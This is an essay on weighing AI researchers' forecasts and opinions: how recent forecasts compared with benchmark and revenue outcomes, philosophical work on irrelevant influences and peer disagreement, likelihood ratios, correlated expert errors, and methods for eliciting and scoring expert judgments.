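| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
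| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The group's forecasts were close on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on two. The group also badly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, so the most enthusiastic juniors had no clear advantage.

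During the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24% on FrontierMath, up from a previous best of 2%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score already exceeded the median end-of-2025 forecast from people who had answered before the announcement. Those who answered afterwards gave much higher forecasts, so their accuracy on this test may be due more to the announcement than to a better understanding of AI.

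The largest error seems to have been in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, their median date for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier than forecast, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

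The panel had considered a similar question only a year before. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts in August and September 2025 on whether AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The median expert gave this a 60% chance by 2040. A quarter gave it at least 81% and another quarter no more than 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). An expert who gave 60% and spread it evenly over the 15 years would have expected only about a 4% chance in any one year. An early success does not by itself refute such a forecast, but nearly all the other AI results also came sooner than experts expected.

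Todd, who writes about AI timelines and took part in the panel, concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were also mostly too slow. But the comparison covers only about 18 months of unusually fast progress, which favours anyone who habitually expects AI to advance quickly. Researchers have sometimes thought their field had been too hopeful. Respondents in later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey.

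### No scores for junior and senior researchers

None of these exercises compares the accuracy of junior and senior AI researchers. They compare experts with superforecasters, company leaders with the public, or people who have short timelines with those who have long ones. The 2025 survey had many juniors but too few veterans for a useful comparison. The suggestion that senior researchers are more cautious because they know more, and that their forecasts are more accurate, therefore remains untested.

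The earlier surveys provide indirect evidence about whether juniors or seniors forecast more accurately. Career length barely predicted HLMI dates, so if it predicts shorter-term forecasts just as poorly, both groups will have underestimated recent progress by about the same amount on average. Individual seniors could still be more accurate than individual juniors if seniors' answers were less scattered.

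Researchers could test this with data they already have. Grace and colleagues looked up the careers of 369 respondents to the 2023 survey, each of whom could have forecast four tasks, giving up to 1,476 forecasts. Some of these can now be checked against events. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is better suited to repeated scoring, because its members answer the same dated questions. When it began, 41 of its 76 computer scientists were professors, and most of the others were early-career researchers or had posts without tenure. Comparing groups of that size would reliably detect only differences of about 0.64 standard deviations or more, so finding a small difference would require many questions or more people.

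A fair test would compare people who answered at the same time, so that nobody benefited from later news. It would also include questions on which progress might disappoint, because asking only about successes favors enthusiasts, just as studying only accepted theories favors early converts.

Accuracy on capability might still be weak evidence of good judgment about risk. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, so forecasters with high and low estimates had been about equally accurate on the questions resolved so far, most of which were not about AI. Risk also depends on how governments and companies respond, which people find harder to predict than capability. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that forecasters with excellent records on AI capabilities have done much worse on politics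 and culture. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and will allow another comparison of accuracy with views on risk.

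## How to weigh opinions shaped by training and career

Most of the important forecasts about AI can't be checked for years, so people who rely on researchers' opinions have to decide how far to trust them before then. Knowing why a researcher holds an opinion can help them decide, but it can't show whether the opinion is true. Philosophers use the term "genetic fallacy" for accepting or rejecting a claim because of how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé, for example, said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. He was right about the ring, even though the daydream was not evidence for it.

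The word "because" makes the fallacy easy to commit. White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, gives the example of someone who believes a friend's new baby is a boy because they remember that the child's name is Owen. The memory causes the belief and is also a good reason for it. When someone says "you doubt language models because you trained in the 1980s", the "because" introduces a cause that is not a reason, but the doubter may also have good reasons.

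The origin of an opinion matters when a listener has nothing else to judge it by, as with Minsky and Papert's guess about deeper networks. A listener can examine an experiment that a sceptic describes, but if the sceptic says only that forty years in the field suggest the method will fail, the listener has only the sceptic's judgment and needs to know how reliable it is.

### Philosophers who agreed with their graduate schools

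An irrelevant influence is a cause of a belief that has no bearing on whether the belief is true. The best-known example comes from G. A. Cohen's *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000). In 1961 Cohen chose to study philosophy at Oxford instead of Harvard, mainly because moving from Montreal to Europe seemed more exciting than moving to Massachusetts. At Oxford he learned to ask whether a statement was analytic (true purely because of what its words mean) or synthetic (true for some further reason). "All bachelors are unmarried" is analytic, while "all bachelors are tetchy" would be synthetic if true.

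In his second year Cohen read an article by Harvard's leading philosopher, W. V. O. Quine, who denied that any truths are analytic. Cohen studied Quine's arguments closely and decided they were bad. But he later noticed that most philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard sided with Quine, and he could not believe this was a coincidence. He concluded that, in some sense, he believed that some truths are analytic because he had gone to Oxford.

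Cohen had read and thought about both sides, but so, presumably, had the Harvard students. He turned the worry into an argument. It is irrational to prefer one view to a rival without good reason, and people lack good reason if they can't justifiably think their grounds are better than those of people who hold the rival view. Many people can see that only their upbringing or schooling explains why they hold one view and others hold the opposite, so their beliefs are irrational. Cohen was reluctant to accept this conclusion and unsure whether the argument worked, and he went on believing in the distinction.

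Boot, in an essay also called *Paradoxes of Conviction*, considers the argument fallacious. But Cohen accepted that people like him had reasons that survived reflection, and asked why those reasons persuaded people at one university and not at the other. It would therefore be hasty to say that he simply confused the cause of a belief with the reason for it.

Cohen made an exception for beliefs with overwhelming evidence. People raised to think the Earth is round might have thought it flat if they had grown up differently, but they can justifiably say their evidence is better. So the worry about the influence of training and career is much weaker for a claim about what a current AI model can do than for a forecast about 2060.

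### When an influence should lower confidence

White suspects that the real problem in Cohen's story is disagreement. Suppose Harvard had no graduate students, but Cohen had good reason to think that any students it took would reject the distinction. White argues that Cohen should still worry, but only because intelligent people would disagree with him if they existed.

Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, suggests asking instead whether the influence might have made people break their own standards of reasoning. A pilot calculates that the plane has enough fuel to reach Hawaii, then notices that it is flying high enough to cause oxygen deprivation, which can impair people's judgement without their noticing. The pilot should become much less confident in the calculation, even if it is flawless. Cohen should do the same if Oxford students tended, by their own standards, to accept their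 teachers' arguments too easily.

But Oxford and Harvard might have taught different standards, which their students then applied perfectly. In that case, Elga thinks, learning about the influence gives Cohen no special reason to lower his confidence. He may feel uneasy, but only because the story reminds him that perfectly consistent beliefs can still be wrong, which is a problem for everyone.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, disagrees with both. Vavova argues that White's account fails because an influence can be worrying even when nobody disagrees, for example if a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't depend on the belief or on the arguments for it.

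In one of Vavova's examples, participants in an experiment watch a video, read some data and become convinced that pets help chronically ill patients. The experimenters then reveal that hidden images in the video made half of the participants misread the data, but they won't say which half. A participant can't reasonably reply, "Pets do help, and I believe that they do, so luckily I must be in the other half." Each participant has a 50% chance of having misread the data and should become less confident.

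By this test, Cohen should also have lost confidence. He thought the two universities were equally good at training philosophers, yet their students reached opposite conclusions, so at least one university was misleading its students, and it could have been his. He would have had a reason to stay confident if he had known, say, that Harvard students were especially likely to copy Quine because he was so charismatic.

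Elga and Vavova would give different advice to some AI researchers. Suppose one researcher learned to accept a system only if there is an explanation of why it handles new cases, while another learned to accept good test results. If each applies their own standard faithfully, Elga would let both keep their conclusions. Vavova would ask each to set the dispute aside and judge whether the other's training was as good as their own. Vavova's advice is more useful to someone listening to both researchers, because a listener who hasn't adopted either standard can't follow Elga's.

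Requiring an independent reason also rules out the common practice of dismissing people as biased because they reject a disputed claim. An enthusiast might argue that a veteran's career must have clouded their judgement, because language models are plainly on the way to general intelligence and the veteran denies it. This argument assumes that the enthusiast is right about language models, which is the question in dispute. An independent reason would be evidence that veterans in general misjudge such questions, and the surveys provide very little, since career length barely predicted researchers' forecasts. Vavova does not require people to prove their reliability before anyone trusts them, because that rule would cast doubt on almost every belief.

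### Disagreement between equals

Philosophers have also asked what two equally capable people should do when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from David Christensen in which friends split a restaurant bill. One works out in their head that each person owes $43, and another, who is just as good at arithmetic, gets $45. Christensen thinks both should consider the two answers about equally likely. They should average their confidence in each answer rather than the answers themselves, since $44 is probably wrong. On this view, if one person gives a claim a 70% chance and an equally capable person gives it 30%, both should move to 50%.

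Elga defended this "equal weight" view in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races. You start out thinking you are equally good at it, and nobody tells you who won. If you were entitled to be 70% confident in your own judgement whenever you disagreed, then after 100 disagreements you could conclude that you had been right about 70 times and your friend about 30. But it would be absurd to conclude that you were the better judge without checking any results.

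Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view throws away the original evidence. If two people have studied strong evidence for a claim and one of them misjudges it, both should still consider that evidence, along with the fact that they read it differently. Kelly thinks that even people who are right should take disagreement into account. A mathematician who has found a genuine proof should lose some confidence if every colleague who examines it calls it unsound, because the mathematician can't be certain who made the mistake. But one colleague's doubts should not leave the mathematician only 50% confident in a sound proof.

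Elga accepts that the equal weight view applies less neatly to real disputes. People who disagree about a large question usually disagree about many connected ones, so they rarely regard each other as equals. The sceptics and worriers who spent weeks debating AI risk also disagreed about how quickly the world changes in general, which left them little neutral ground for judging each other's reliability. Because opponents rarely see each other as equals, Elga's view does not require people to give up all their controversial opinions. But this also makes it easy for two camps to dismiss each other, since each can treat the other's mistakes on related questions as proof of poor judgement.

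Kelly and Elga disagree mainly about what to do with evidence one has assessed oneself. A politician or journalist who can't assess the technical evidence has little to add to the experts' opinions. Kelly's account still helps such a person because it treats an opinion as evidence only to the extent that it reliably indicates the truth, as a weather forecaster's prediction of rain does when rain tends to follow.

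### Five tests for choosing between experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, identified five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to judge which experts are reliable. The table applies each kind to AI.

| Evidence | How to use it for AI researchers | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The arguments experts give for their views and against their rivals' | See whether each side answers the other's best objection | Novices can mistake a fluent answer for a good one |
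| Agreement from other experts | Look at surveys of the field | The experts may have learned from one another |
| Other people's assessments of their expertise, including formal credentials | Check their posts, prizes and publications | People with equal credentials often disagree, as Hinton and LeCun do about risk |
| Their interests and biases | Ask who pays them and what they have publicly committed to | Almost everyone who knows the subject well has some stake in it |
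| Their track record | Look for dated forecasts with known outcomes | Few exist, and fewer concern long-term risk |

People who explain an opinion by the researcher's age or training are using only the fourth kind of evidence, and a weak version of it, because they usually guess at the bias without measuring it. Track records would be the best evidence where enough of them exist, since they would show the effect of any bias even if nobody knew its source.

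### What a stubborn person's opinion is worth

A likelihood ratio measures how much an opinion should count. It is the probability that a person would express the opinion if it were true, divided by the probability that they would express it if it were false. Multiplying the odds that the opinion is true, as estimated before hearing it, by this ratio gives the new odds.

Take the sceptical view that current methods will stall well short of general intelligence. Suppose that a researcher who is attached to a rival method would be sceptical 95% of the time if this view were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Then:

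ratio if the researcher stays sceptical = 0.95 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2

ratio if the researcher changes sides = 0.20 / 0.05 = 4

A listener who is 50% confident in the sceptical view should become only 54% confident after hearing the researcher repeat it. But if the researcher abandons the view, the listener should become 80% confident that it is false. The next table compares this researcher with a less attached colleague.

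| | Attached researcher | Less attached researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being sceptical if the sceptical view is true | 95% | 80% |
| Chance of being sceptical if it is false | 80% | 30% |
| Ratio for staying sceptical | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Ratio for changing sides | 4 | 3.5 |

When a researcher is attached to a paradigm, their scepticism loses most of its value as evidence, but a change of mind becomes slightly stronger evidence. This is why people took more notice when Sutskever questioned scaling than when LeCun did.

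Even the attached researcher's scepticism has a likelihood ratio above 1, so it still counts a little in favour of the sceptical view. Some people use Clarke's law to treat a veteran's doubt as a sign that a method will succeed. That inference requires a ratio below 1, which means veterans must be more likely to doubt methods that work than methods that fail. This is possible, but a listener would need evidence of it.

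These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI researchers. The value of a change of mind as evidence also depends on its cause. If the researcher has just taken a job at a company that builds language models, the chance that they would change sides even if the sceptical view were true may be much higher than 5%, which would make the ratio much lower than 4.

The ratio of 4 applies to a researcher whom the listener was already following, not to one who is in the news for changing sides. Among 200 attached researchers, about 10 would change sides if the sceptical view were true and about 40 if it were false. At least one reversal is almost certain either way, so a report of a single reversal is very weak evidence. The listener needs to know how many of the 200 changed.

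### When a hundred opinions count as five

Weak evidence can add up. If 20 attached researchers stay sceptical and their opinions are independent, their combined ratio is about 1.19 multiplied by itself 20 times, or roughly 31. But researchers who trained together, read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number of opinions allows for this:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

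In the formula, n is the number of people and r is the correlation between any two people's errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which measures how far the average is likely to stray. If each person's estimate has variance v, the average of n estimates has variance v × (1 + (n − 1) × r) / n. The average of m independent estimates has variance v / m. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

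For 100 researchers whose errors correlate at 0.2, the effective number is 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8. Asking 1,000 researchers raises it only to 4.98, and it can never exceed 1 / r, which is 5. The 20 attached researchers count as about four, which would cut their combined ratio from 31 to about 2. (That last step is only a rough guide, because the formula is for averages of estimates.)

Even a small correlation between forecasters' errors matters in a large survey. If the errors of the 1,714 people who forecast the date of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2023 correlated at just 0.02, their forecasts would give about as much information about the date as 49 independent ones. The survey would still measure the field's opinion precisely, but it would be a much less precise guide to the date itself.

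Consulting a wider variety of experts helps more than consulting a larger number. If errors correlate at 0.2 within each of two camps and not at all between them, ten people from each camp count as about seven independent people, which is more than a single camp of any size could provide. This assumes that both camps are equally accurate, so it does not justify adding an ill-informed group for balance.

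The formula uses the correlation between people's errors, not their opinions. Chemists all agree that water contains hydrogen, but their agreement isn't evidence of a shared mistake. Estimating how strongly errors correlate requires comparing many people's answers to questions whose outcomes are known. Without that comparison, a listener can only guess from how much the researchers have in common.

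### Applying the discount to everyone

Veterans are not the only people whose careers could affect their opinions.

| Group | Why its members might lean one way | What would carry more weight coming from them |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans | Their skills and reputation may depend on older methods | Raising their estimate of the new methods |
| Newcomers | They may have seen only rapid progress | Predicting a long slowdown |
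| Safety researchers | Many chose the field because they were already worried | Lowering their estimate of the risk |
| Company staff | Their pay or shares may depend on the company's success | Reporting that its models are disappointing or unsafe |

Applying the discount to only one group can produce almost any conclusion. Suppose four independent veterans expect current methods to stall and four independent newcomers expect them to succeed. A listener who starts at 50% and treats all eight alike stays at 50%. If the listener instead gives each veteran's opinion a likelihood ratio of 1.2 and each newcomer's a ratio of 2.7, the listener ends up 96% confident in the newcomers' view. The whole shift comes from discounting the veterans more heavily, since the listener has learned nothing new about AI.

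The discounts need not be equal, but evidence should determine their size. At present, there is better evidence that views on risk correlate with research community than with seniority. The differences between communities are probably due largely to selection. In the earlier example, a fifth of all students were seriously worried about AI, compared with 93% of those who went into safety. A listener who wants to know how machine-learning students in general see the risk should use the fifth, because the 93% mostly reflects who applied. But selection doesn't make safety researchers' arguments any worse, and they may know more about the subject than people who never considered working on it.

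Financial interest is harder to correct for because it can push in either direction. Company staff might play down a danger to avoid regulation, or talk it up because a dangerous product sounds powerful to investors. If a listener would use financial interest to explain away both statements, it gives no reason to discount either. Listeners can avoid this problem by deciding which way the interest should push before they hear what the person thinks. University researchers have interests too. For example, those who can't afford the largest models have a reason to hope that model size isn't all that matters.

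### Why a field needs some stubborn people

A researcher's attachment to a paradigm may be good for research even when it makes the researcher a poor guide for outsiders. In a 1959 lecture, "The Essential Tension", Kuhn argued that successful scientists need to be traditionalists as well as rebels. Scientists who work within an approach for years, instead of giving up at the first difficulty, can learn what it can do and are the most likely to discover exactly where it fails.

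The philosopher Philip Kitcher made a related argument about whole communities in "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990). A made-up case shows how it works. A field has 100 researchers and two possible methods. If everyone uses the better method, A, the field has a 70% chance of solving its problem. If 20 people move to method B, the chance that A succeeds falls slightly, to 68%, and B has a 25% chance. The chance that at least one method succeeds is:

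1 − (0.32 × 0.75) = 76%

The field does better when some people work on the less promising method, B. But if all 100 researchers chose the method most likely to succeed, none would pick B. Kitcher pointed out that ambition can correct this. With 20 people on B, each has about a 1.25% chance of being the one who solves the problem, compared with 0.85% for each of the 80 on A. Researchers who want personal credit therefore have a reason to switch to B. Stubborn researchers who refuse to leave B can also keep it going.

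The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to study how a community can settle on an answer too early. In his models, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods currently seems better, then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. If every scientist hears about every result, a few unlucky results can lead the whole community to drop the better method, and nobody then collects the data that would reveal the mistake. Communities in which scientists heard from fewer colleagues took longer to agree but were more often right.

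Suppose a new method works 60% of the time and the standard one 50%. Researchers try the new method ten times and will abandon it if it works fewer than five times. There is a 17% chance they will drop the better method. If one stubborn researcher ignores the result and tries it 100 more times, there is only about a 3% chance that it will work in half of those trials or fewer.

In "The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity" (2010), Zollman found that strong initial beliefs could protect a community, just as limited communication could. But combining the two made things worse because the scientists took too long to agree. Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that limiting communication helps only in a fairly narrow range of cases, when the problem is hard because the methods are close in quality or the data are scarce. When the evidence is clear, sharing it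 widely works better.

The survival of neural networks through their unpopular years fits these models quite well, but people tell that story because the method succeeded. Other researchers have spent their careers on approaches that never worked, and a field that encourages persistence has to support their work too.

### What research needs and what policy needs

These arguments are about what researchers should work on, not what they should believe. A scientist can spend ten years on a method while thinking it has only a 25% chance of success, just as an investor can buy shares in a company that will probably fail. But few people find it easy to work that hard on something they expect to fail, so many persistent researchers are probably more confident than the evidence justifies. Their overconfidence can help their research, but a government that takes it at face value will make worse decisions.

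A research funder and a regulator may treat the same person differently. The funder could reasonably support a stubborn advocate of a neglected approach, because backing a few such people improves the field's chances of success. The regulator needs the best estimate of what will happen, so it should give the advocate's confidence less weight.

Policy also depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent a disaster costing $50 billion. The measure is worth buying if the disaster has more than a 2% chance of happening. Two experts who put the chance at 5% and 40% disagree strongly, but both estimates support the measure. A smaller disagreement, between 1% and 3%, would change the decision. Policymakers should therefore ask experts for probabilities as well as whether they are worried, and try hardest to settle the disagreements that would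 change the decision.

### Better ways to collect and combine opinions

Survey organisers can make it easier to check for the effects of training and career by publishing each subgroup's results, size and range of uncertainty. Readers told only that seniority had "no significant effect" can't tell whether the effect was small or the sample was. Subgroup results also let readers choose their own weights. If 90 newcomers give a disaster a 10% chance on average and 10 veterans give it 4%, the average across all 100 people is 9.4% and the average of the two groups is 7%, and neither is the single correct figure.

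Organisers should also ask experts for their reasons. Penn State's *Expert Judgments*, part of an online course, recommends splitting complex judgements into simpler ones, recording how the expert thinks the system works, and separating technical questions from questions of value. Organisers could split a question about AI catastrophe into whether highly capable systems will exist, whether people will lose control of them, and how much damage would follow. Whether a 2% risk is acceptable is a question of value, on which AI researchers have no special authority.

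Asking about cruxes, as in the long debates between sceptics and worriers, gives a further check on attachment. Suppose that a researcher puts the chance of a disaster at 20%. The researcher also thinks that AI systems have a 30% chance of failing a certain safety test next year, and that a failure would raise the estimate to 40%. If the systems pass, the estimate should fall to:

(0.20 − 0.30 × 0.40) / 0.70 = 11%

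A researcher who would raise a 20% risk estimate to 40% after a failed test, but leave it at 20% after a pass, is being inconsistent, because a pass should lower the estimate if a failure would raise it. Writing down both answers before the test makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result later, and experiments on scientists' judgements suggest that bias can enter at that stage.

Listeners can take a similar precaution by deciding how much to trust each expert before learning the expert's conclusion. An assistant could tell them about each expert's experience, interests and past forecasts while withholding the expert's name and opinion. This follows Elga's advice to judge people's reliability while setting the disputed question aside.

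Where scored forecasts exist, they should largely replace guesses about bias. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0. Lower scores are better, and if an event happens, a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 while a forecast of 30% scores 0.49. Risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a method in which experts first answer test questions from their own field, chosen so that the organisers know the answers or will soon learn them. The organisers then give more weight to experts whose stated uncertainty matches how often they are right and whose answers are reasonably precise.

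A few scores are not enough to rank people, especially when the questions are related. The effective-number formula applies to questions as well as to people. If success on any two of 20 questions about AI benchmarks correlates at 0.5, the 20 questions count as only about two, and a forecaster who did well on them may have been right just once about the pace of progress. Until a forecaster has answered many kinds of question, it is safest to keep their weight close to everyone else's and adjust it gradually as results come in.
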